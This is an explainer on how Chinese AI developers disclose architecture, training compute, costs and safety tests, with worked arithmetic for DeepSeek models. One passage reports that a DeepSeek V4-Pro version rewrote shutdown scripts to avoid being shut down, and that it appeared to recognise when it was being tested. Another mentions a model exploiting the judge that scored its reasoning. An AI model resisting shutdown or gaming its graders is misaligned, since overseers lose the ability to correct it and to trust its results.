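# Technical Reporting and Safety Disclosure by Chinese AI Labs

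## The documents AI developers publish and how to check them

A company that releases a large AI model usually publishes an account of it. The account may describe how engineers built and trained the model, and what happened when testers tried to get harmful behaviour out of it. Chinese developers tend to write at length about the engineering and briefly, if at all, about the safety tests. The leading American developers tend to say more about safety tests and treat much of their engineering as a trade secret.

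DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, is a good example of how Chinese labs report their work. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models that can take in a million tokens at once (tokens are chunks of text, often parts of words). Inputs this long are difficult because of attention, the step in which a model weighs each token against the ones before it. The computation required grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek reduces it by compressing the stored record of several tokens into one entry. The report describes the method in nineteen numbered equations and gives the settings. In the larger model, V4-Pro, one type of layer packs 4 tokens into an entry and uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries for each new token, while another packs 128 tokens into an entry and uses all the entries. The report also states that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numerical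 values a model learns in training) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The table of contents runs from architecture to benchmark results and has no heading on safety or misuse tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), by contrast, is 231 pages long, with chapters on topics including cyber attack, election integrity and honesty. But American developers often withhold the kind of figure that DeepSeek prints in its abstract. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), for example, gives no parameter count, architecture or training data for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, one of the models it tested, because OpenAI has not disclosed them.

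### The types of document

A technical report is a developer's paper, written for other engineers, on how it built, trained and benchmarked a model. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company also tells chip makers how much network bandwidth per unit of computing power is enough and asks them not to devote chip area to more. Journals rarely review these papers. The well-known exception is the report on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of early 2025.

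A model card is a short document that describes a model's properties, intended uses, test results and limits for people who want to run it. DeepSeek keeps the card for its V4.1-Flash model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in a tab beside the model's files, licence and technical report.

A system card is much longer than a model card. In it, the developer reports safety tests, safeguards and the decision to release the model, for regulators, corporate customers and outside researchers who want to know whether that decision was sound. Developers and commentators use the two names loosely, so a document's contents matter more than its title.

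A safety framework is a published policy that links levels of risk to safeguards and release decisions. Unlike all of these other documents, it isn't specific to one model. Regulators and the public can hold the company to it. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework by the summer of 2026.

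A safety evaluation is any test of harmful output, refusal, privacy, bias, dangerous capability or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse). A dangerous-capability evaluation is a type of safety evaluation that measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, in areas such as biology, cyber attacks or loss of control. Refusal tests, even thousands of them, don't show a lab what its model could do if it stopped refusing.

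Chinese labs sometimes publish narrower safety disclosures. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it reported that the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without its risk-reduction measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* pointed out that nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

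Finally, an open-weight model is one that lets anyone download its trained parameters, or "weights", whether or not its data and code are public. Chinese companies and newspapers mostly say "open source", though People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that in AI the phrase primarily means open weights. Outsiders can run their own tests on the weights, which makes up for some of what a developer doesn't disclose. But the developer has little power to restrict, monitor or update a model once copies have spread, so any problem it missed by skipping a test before release is harder to fix afterwards.

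### What a Western system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is a fairly typical example. The executive summary begins with the tests that Anthropic runs before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Much of the argument there relies on comparison with Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

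The rest of the outline changes little from one Anthropic card to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, names the dangers that the policy tests address: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. The cards report cyber attack results separately, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names the individual cyber tests. The next chapters cover more ordinary use. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists their topics as the model's safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, and the model's safety as an agent, meaning when it acts through tools such as a browser. A long alignment assessment follows, and the cards also include general capability results.

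A good card also includes unfavorable results. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported regressions in how the model responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic said that changes to the chatbot's standing instructions had largely addressed both problems.

A long card can still lack rigour, however. The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5* that models now score near the maximum on tests of autonomy, and that Anthropic was falling back on impressions. Anthropic is also the most forthcoming of the Western developers, so comparing Chinese labs only with Anthropic holds them to the highest Western standard of disclosure. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. thezvi's earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Google's brief overview of its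 Gemini 3 Pro tests with some 150 pages from Anthropic, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they did not publish.

### The Chinese developers and their weights

Ten Chinese developers come up repeatedly, and some of them changed course on weights within a single year. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* described leading labs holding back their best models because they needed revenue. By late summer large open releases were arriving again, and the Chinese blog FuneralAI, in *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, argued that they were narrowing the gap with closed American models. As of late November 2026 the position is roughly this:

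- DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, V4.1-Flash among them, under the permissive MIT licence.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and does both. It offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services in the spring, then announced open weights for its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, as Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* reported.
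- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. In July it published the weights of Kimi K3 together with a technical report and key training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), and by late November it had published those of K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Most are open, but it kept GLM-5-Turbo closed.
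- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models and opened its video generator H3 in August.
- StepFun is a startup that publishes open models; The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* lists it among more than a dozen Chinese organisations that do.
- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, is on the same list, yet it keeps its leading video model, Seedance 2.0, proprietary.
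- Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, publishes open models as well.
- Baidu, the search company, argued for closed models until it opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) is careful to say that Baidu has opened only some of its flagships.
- Xiaomi, the phone maker, publishes the weights of its MiMo models.

Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their flagship models closed. None of the ten Chinese companies keeps all its models closed, but with Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, an assessor should check whether a document covers the model people can download or the one the company sells as a service.

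Launch dates need the same care, because developers often release a model's weights after they launch the service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Inc. Russia, and published the weights on 27 July. A safety result published on 20 July would have come after the launch but before the weights.

### The assessor's checklist

Ten checks cover most of what anyone will want to know about a lab's disclosure.

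1. Architecture and method. Could another team rebuild the design from what the developer has written? Look for layer counts, total and active parameters (the part of the model in use for any one token), and the steps of training.
2. Compute. Does the developer state how many arithmetic operations the training took? If it does not, do the published parameters and tokens allow an estimate?
3. Data. Which sources, from what dates, under what licences? The passage on data in *DeepSeek-V4* has categories such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and no named sources.
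4. Safety results. Is there a finding for this particular model, or only a general statement that the company tests its models?
5. Dangerous capabilities. Did anyone test for help with biological weapons or cyber attack, or for loss of control, and does a safety framework fix what follows from a bad result?
6. Incidents. Has the developer, or anyone else, reported agents misbehaving or a breach of security?
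7. Legal filings. What has the lab had to register with Chinese regulators, what do foreign laws demand of it, and how much of either can the public see?
8. Index scores. How do outside graders rate the lab, and on what evidence?
9. Outside tests. What have independent testers found when they ran the model themselves?
10. User privacy. What does the lab disclose about the data its apps collect and where it keeps them, and what have regulators made of that?

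The first five checks start from the developer's own documents so that the assessor can establish what the lab has claimed before considering anyone else's view. For a Chinese lab, the technical report will usually settle the first check and provide material for the second. The assessor is most likely to find nothing on the fourth and fifth checks, and how they record that result matters most there.

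### Two rules of reading

The first rule is to cite the exact model version. "DeepSeek V4" is a family of models, and even a request for a specific model through the API (the interface programs use to send requests to a hosted model) may go to a different one. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro. From 04:00 UTC on 14 September, it would route every request for "deepseek-v4-pro" to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture and less than half the parameters, until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone who ran a safety benchmark under that name on 13 September and again on 15 September would have tested two different models.

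Two API names can also refer to the same model. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* used two DeepSeek names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", which both resolved to V4-Flash, in different modes. The researchers recorded the API identifier and the date of access, and assessors should do the same.

Dates in model names matter because versions of the same model can differ in safety. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reported that DeepSeek upgraded V4.1-Flash to V4.1-Flash-1017 in October, about a month after the original's release. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, compared the 0424 and 0813 versions of V4-Pro and found the later one substantially safer, so a finding about the April version is poor evidence about the August one. Results also depend on whether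 the model is tested with added guardrails. To avoid being shut down, the 0813 version rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without them and in 12 percent with them. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested in this way, so both figures call for caution.

Figures for the same model can also differ between documents. DeepSeek's announcement describes V4.1-Flash as a 552-billion-parameter model. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion "backbone" parameters and another 196 billion in a component called Engram, for a total of 748 billion. Documents can change after publication too. In a revised card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one web-search score from 86.81% to 86.57% after it found that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes. Someone who quotes the old figure will seem to have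 made a mistake, even though the difference is trivial.

The second rule is to record "not published" separately from "not done". The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine of the ten developers above (all but Xiaomi) and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies could have run tests in private. A lab should get no credit for that possibility, since outsiders can't check unpublished tests, but a report should not claim that a lab does not test its models unless the lab has said so.

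In practice, four entries are enough for each check: the developer published a result, the developer mentioned a test but withheld the result, the assessor found nothing, or the developer said it did not test. Each entry needs a date and a note of where the assessor looked, because later publications can change it. For example, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment, which came out on 26 November, more than two months after DeepSeek had begun phasing V4-Pro out of its API. An assessor who wrote "nothing found" on 25 November would have needed to correct the entry a day later, and "not done" would have been wrong even when it was written.

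## Checking architecture and training methods

The first check is whether another team could rebuild a model from what its developer has written. *DeepSeek-V4* is a good document to practise on because DeepSeek reports enough numbers for a reader to test some of them against others.

V4-Pro has a stated total of 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Only a fraction are active because the models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts plus one that every token uses. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of the 61 layers, the experts total 1.55 trillion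 parameters, nearly all of the stated total.

The published settings also account for the number of active parameters. Each token uses seven experts per layer, which total 28 billion parameters across all layers. The attention matrices, at their published dimensions, add roughly 19 billion and the vocabulary tables about 2 billion, for a total of 49 billion. The match shows that the detailed settings and the headline figures belong to the same model, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained the model as described. Readers can't do this check when a lab publishes only a headline figure.

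### The design of V4

Simple arithmetic can also help check V4's compressed attention. In a text of a million tokens, layers that pack 128 tokens into each entry have about 7,800 entries, few enough to use in full. Layers that pack 4 tokens into each entry have 250,000, so they need a small scoring component to choose among them. Both types of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. DeepSeek estimates that at this length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for stored entries that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

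A less familiar change concerns residual connections. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running record that passes from the first layer to the last. V4 carries four such records side by side. DeepSeek writes the update at layer *l* as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where *X* holds the four records. *A* blends them into one input, *F* is the layer itself, and *C* spreads the layer's output back over the four. *B* mixes the old records with one another, and that is where the trouble starts. If the mixing enlarged the numbers by 10% at every layer, they would be more than 300 times too big after 61 layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers of the unconstrained version.

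Its fix is to allow no negative numbers in *B* and to make every row and column add up to 1. Mixing then amounts to averaging. Suppose two records hold 10 and 2, and each keeps 80% of itself and takes 20% of the other. They become 8.4 and 3.6, so the total is still 12 and neither number exceeds 10. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. To get such a matrix, the software makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek puts the added running time at 6.7% of a stage of its training pipeline. A competent engineer could program all of this from the text.

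DeepSeek also prints the full algorithm for Muon, the optimizer, which is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Muon reshapes each update so that it alters a matrix about equally in every direction instead of mostly in one or two, and DeepSeek includes the coefficients for all ten reshaping steps. DeepSeek explains that it left out QK-Clip, a safeguard that Moonshot AI had added to Muon in *Kimi K2* (2025), because V4 already normalises the quantities that QK-Clip restrains.

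DeepSeek is fairly candid about the loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's error, that occurred during training. Going back to a saved copy helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and it describes two remedies. The first chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. The software switches this on after a spike, and training takes about 20% longer while it is on. The second caps certain values at 10. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

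This candour has limits, since the passage on instability doesn't say how many spikes there were or how old the older parameters are. Moonshot claimed in *Kimi K2* that its own run had no loss spikes, and outsiders would need the training logs to check either account. DeepSeek may also have had a bigger failure. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays a story by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, based on unnamed insiders, about a relatively serious training failure in mid-2025 while DeepSeek was adapting to different chips. The passage on spikes doesn't make clear whether this was the same problem.

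### Training specialists and merging them

Pre-training produces a base model that continues text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. For V4's post-training, DeepSeek took the unusual approach of training separate specialist models and then teaching one model to imitate them all.

1. DeepSeek took the base model and fine-tuned a copy on good examples from one field, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or following instructions.
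2. It improved each copy with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.
3. It scored the attempts in two ways. For tasks with a checkable result, simple rules or software tests were enough. For the rest, such as writing, the model itself graded answers against a written rubric, and DeepSeek trained its grading along with its answering.
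4. It merged more than ten of these specialists into one model by distillation, meaning that it trained one model on the outputs of others. The student model writes an answer of its own. At every token, the relevant specialist supplies its probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those.

The last step has a formula:

$$L = \sum_i w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

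The *D* term measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of specialist *i*, and *w* is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. *D* is largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a very low probability under the specialist. Earlier projects reduced computation by comparing only the probability of the token the student had generated. DeepSeek argues that this shortcut makes the training signal noisy and often unstable, and it describes the storage techniques that made the full comparison practical.

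DeepSeek's outline of V4's training covers every step but omits several details. It doesn't give the values of the weights used in the merging step or any of the rubrics used for grading. The weights and rubrics shape how a model behaves, so without them a reader learns much more about how DeepSeek trained V4 than about what it rewarded V4 for.

### The R1 method

For the reinforcement learning in step 2, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that became famous with R1. DeepSeek's R1 report of January 2025 explains it well. Older methods train a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

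$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward for an answer, *G* is the number of answers, and *A*, the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If the model gets three out of four right, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has about −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore count for a lot. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The rest of the method limits how far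 a single update can move the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

The rewards for R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, were just as simple. A program checked the final answer to a maths problem, or ran the model's code against tests. A second reward was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model under long training tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It used neural reward models only for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

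The R1 report also has a section on failures, which is rare in this industry. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and harder to label as right or wrong on a large scale, and the model could exploit the judge that scored them. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaGo, in which software explores many possible continuations before it commits to one. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. Knowing about these two expensive failures may be as useful to a rival lab as knowing a method that works.

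### What another team could rebuild

Outside researchers have tried to reproduce the R1 method. When Hugging Face launched Open R1 in January 2025 to reproduce the model in the open, it listed what DeepSeek had left out: how it had assembled its reasoning data, and its training code and settings. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored 30 points on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. The researchers suggested that the R1 report might have omitted critical details. They reached 50 only after making several changes, including discarding problems that the model solved on every attempt or on none. They released their code and data.

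My reading of that episode would be wrong if it stopped at "R1 failed to replicate", so the two findings are best kept apart.

Another team confirmed the central idea that simple rewards and group comparison produce strong reasoning. Following only the written recipe, however, gave a score well below the published one.

A team could reimplement V4's architecture, but it would need DeepSeek's published inference code and the V3 report as well as the V4 report. DeepSeek refers readers to the code for details missing from the V4 report, and to the V3 report for any settings the V4 report doesn't mention. Hugging Face's post on *DeepSeek-V4* lists four downloadable checkpoints, a base version and a finished version of each model. With a base version, a team can skip pre-training and try out its own post-training. It would first have to train its own specialist models, because DeepSeek's aren't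 among the four checkpoints. A team couldn't repeat the pre-training because DeepSeek doesn't name its data sources.

Other developers mostly borrow parts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that takes its depth, width and attention settings for three sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3, and its expert layers from an earlier DeepSeek design. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model made by merging twelve specialist models into one, using a method much like V4's. Both projects show that other engineers found the descriptions, or the shared ideas behind them, complete enough to build on. Neither is a replication, because neither team set out to reproduce a published result.

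### Reports from other Chinese labs

Moonshot AI comes closest to DeepSeek's level of detail. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), named the main components and promised a full report, which came out with the weights. The abstract of that report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The stated total is again consistent with the published dimensions. Based on Moonshot AI's model card, the 896 experts in each of 92 layers together hold about 2.72 trillion parameters.

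The weights allow a further check. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes K3's layer pattern from the configuration file that Moonshot released with them. In that pattern, 69 layers use a form of attention that needs less compute and has a fixed-size memory, and 24 use a fuller form. The model card has the same numbers.

Third-party summaries are less reliable. The newsletter ArXivIQ's review, *Kimi K3*, divides the model's 93 layers into eight blocks of 12, which would make 96. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* lists seven blocks of 12 and one of 9, which correctly total 93.

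K3's post-training resembles V4's. Moonshot trained nine specialists, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of effort, and distilled them into one model. It also released more of its tools than most labs do. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes, counts six engineering repositories under permissive licences, including the software that ran the agents' practice environments. The model's weights have a more restrictive licence.

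Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) presents new algorithms for training agents on long tasks and describes adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms. Moonshot took its comparison scores for the later GLM-5.2 from a release blog. Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) explains four stages of post-training and states that the reasoning stage used 3,995 problems, but *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) cites a blog post for Qwen3.5. Such a citation is a reason to look for a report, but it doesn't show that none exists.

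MiniMax published a full report on its M1 model in June 2025, including parameter counts and a new reinforcement learning algorithm. That October, it dropped M1's efficient attention in its M2 model and explained the decision in a blog post. Such posts can be frank and useful, but they rarely contain the tables of settings needed to rebuild the model.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about closed flagships. ByteDance didn't release the weights of Seed1.5-Thinking in 2025, but its report gave the model's size as 200 billion parameters, with 20 billion active, and discussed the training at length. An assessor can't assume those figures apply to ByteDance's newer products. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* mentions a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters, previewed on 19 July 2026, whose developer had not disclosed its attention layout. The size matches Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.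 If that is the model, the layout may have become public when Alibaba released the weights, because the configuration file would show it even if Alibaba never described it.

### What Western developers disclose

The closed American labs disclose far less on all these points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as reasons to withhold the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) names some methods, such as training on human feedback and on a written set of principles, but omits the settings and the parameter count. Outsiders could not attempt the calculation at the start of this section for either model.

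OpenAI disclosed much more when it released weights. Its 2025 model card for gpt-oss-120b lists 36 layers and 128 experts per layer, four of them active, but contains little about the model's training. DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's openness when it trained V4, and credits OpenAI's 2025 work for the cap on extreme values that helped steady the training.

The fullest disclosure comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. For OLMo 3 (2025), it published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so another team could rerun the training or study it at any stage. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of V4-Pro's total, and the institute had no flagship product to protect. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their models' designs and final weights but withheld the training data and much of what they rewarded during training.

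## Working out training compute and cost

A developer that publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens has given outsiders enough to estimate its training compute, even if it never states a total. Engineers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the total FLOP, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies by each active parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and that takes about four more. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, calls this the standard estimate and applies it to a single training step of Kimi K2, with the tokens in one batch as *D*.

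For V4-Pro, 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For V4-Flash, 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The most likely mistake is to use total parameters instead of active ones. For V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, this would make the estimate more than 30 times too high, because only the experts that the router selects process each token.

### How far to trust the estimate

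Meta is one of the few large developers to publish its own training compute total, so its figure can test the formula. Its 2024 report on Llama 3 gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model, which matches the formula's result for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The estimate for V4-Pro needs more care because it is only 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk and adds duties. The formula omits several things that could push the total over that threshold.

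One thing the formula leaves out is the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. The settings in *DeepSeek-V4* allow a rough correction. Training began on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, in which an average token has some 2,000 others before it. That token attends to 128 recent tokens, plus about 512 entries in a layer that packs 4 tokens into each entry, or about 16 in a layer that packs 128. Each comparison takes about 262,000 operations (128 attention heads, 512 numbers per head, four operations per number). Over 61 layers, this adds about 6 billion operations per token to the 98 billion that the formula gives for the same forward pass.

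So attention adds about 6%. The formula also overcounts by about 2% because it includes the input vocabulary table, which the software reads from without doing any multiplication. With both corrections, the total is about 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. But DeepSeek packs several documents into a sequence and stops tokens from attending across them, so if most documents were short, the total would fall below the threshold. Later stages with sequences of up to a million tokens would raise it again. The entry for V4-Pro should therefore be "about 10²⁵", without claiming that the total is above or below the threshold.

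The estimate also excludes post-training. DeepSeek doesn't say how much compute it used to train V4's specialists and run them as teachers. R1's published chip hours for post-training came to about 5% of those for V3, the model it started from. A similar share would take V4-Pro over 10²⁵. The formula leaves out abandoned runs too, including any that failed in 2025, and the stretches of training that DeepSeek repeated after loss spikes.

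### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the model cost $5.576 million to train, which became the most famous cost figure in Chinese AI. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and needed 180,000 GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) per trillion tokens. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million GPU hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The $5.576 million estimate assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. At $3, the same run would cost about $8.4 million.

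The hours are plausible. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second during pre-training. An H800's theoretical maximum is about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. Both calculations show that the reported number of chips would have been enough, but not how many DeepSeek actually used.

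V3's mixture-of-experts design helps explain why it was cheap to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's GPU hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many, and credits algorithmic advances for V3's performance. The mixture-of-experts design is one of those advances, and it accounts for nearly all of the gap in hours. The two models trained on about the same number of tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. Both training runs performed nearly the same number of operations per second on each chip. DeepSeek still deserves credit for reaching that speed on H800s, which have slower connections between chips than Meta's H100s, and for getting a competitive model out of so few active parameters.

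DeepSeek states that its total excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which it tested architectures, algorithms and data. A count of GPU hours also can't include salaries or the cost of acquiring data. A smaller omission is the cost of training the R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training to teach V3 to reason, which has no line in the cost table.

### R1's $294,000

The first version of the R1 report, in January 2025, had no figures for cost or hardware, as heise's *Deepseek-R1* noted. The figures appeared that September with the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which refers readers to the supplement for the total. The current version of the original report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same passage on cost and gives the number of chips as "64*8" H800s, which is 512.

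Some reposts of the story say 648 chips, probably because someone lost the asterisk. The arithmetic settles it:

- R1-Zero: 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU hours.
- R1: 512 chips for 80 hours, or about 41,000.
- Creating the examples for fine-tuning: 5,000.

The total is 147,000 chip-hours, which costs $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. With 648 chips, the cost would be about $370,000. The report also describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours, but only the 80-hour figure produces the published total.

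News reports gave the correct chip count but often left out part of the calculation. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* and TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* both describe 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost $82,000. Most of the $294,000 was spent on R1-Zero.

### What the "$6 million model" cost

When V3 came out, the blogger Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. Others soon treated the figure as the price of the whole project, and then R1's $294,000 as the price of a complete model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* complained that public discussion often confused pre-training with the reinforcement learning that came after it. The figures in circulation cover different things:

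| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About $5.3 million | Pre-training of V3 | V3's later stages, and everything in the next row |
| $5.576 million | All three stages of V3's official training | Earlier research, trial runs, staff, data |
| $294,000 | R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning examples | The V3 base model, preparatory experiments on a smaller model, staff |
| About $5.9 million | V3 and R1 together | The same research, trial runs, staff and data |

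All four figures are rental equivalents, which even careful outlets miss. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds V3's cost to R1's, but it says the company "spent" about $6 million on the base model. DeepSeek only calculated what renting the chips would have cost.

Sceptics mostly point to the size of DeepSeek's operation. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to roughly 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 that run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. If SemiAnalysis is right, a great deal of money went into hardware, but that doesn't contradict the V3 report. With 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could get 2.788 million GPU hours in about 56 hours. The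 final run could easily have been a small part of DeepSeek's chip use that year, and the company never claimed otherwise.

"$6 million" is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with a finished recipe. It is a bad estimate of the cost of developing V3 from nothing, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how far off it is. It is usually compared with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training the company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman gave no breakdown, so the two numbers may not cover the same kind of spending.

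### Which developers state their hardware

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, has a useful test for disclosure of hardware and training time. A developer gets no credit for hardware if it describes only the chips it generally uses, or names the chips used for a model without saying how many. For training time, the test requires both the calendar duration and the hardware hours.

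*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects such figures for several models. The table below combines some of them with the figures above. The last column is calculated with the formula. A dash means none of these sources gives a number.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chips | GPU hours | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 14.8T | 2,048 H800 | 2.788M | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
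| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B | 33T | – | – | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
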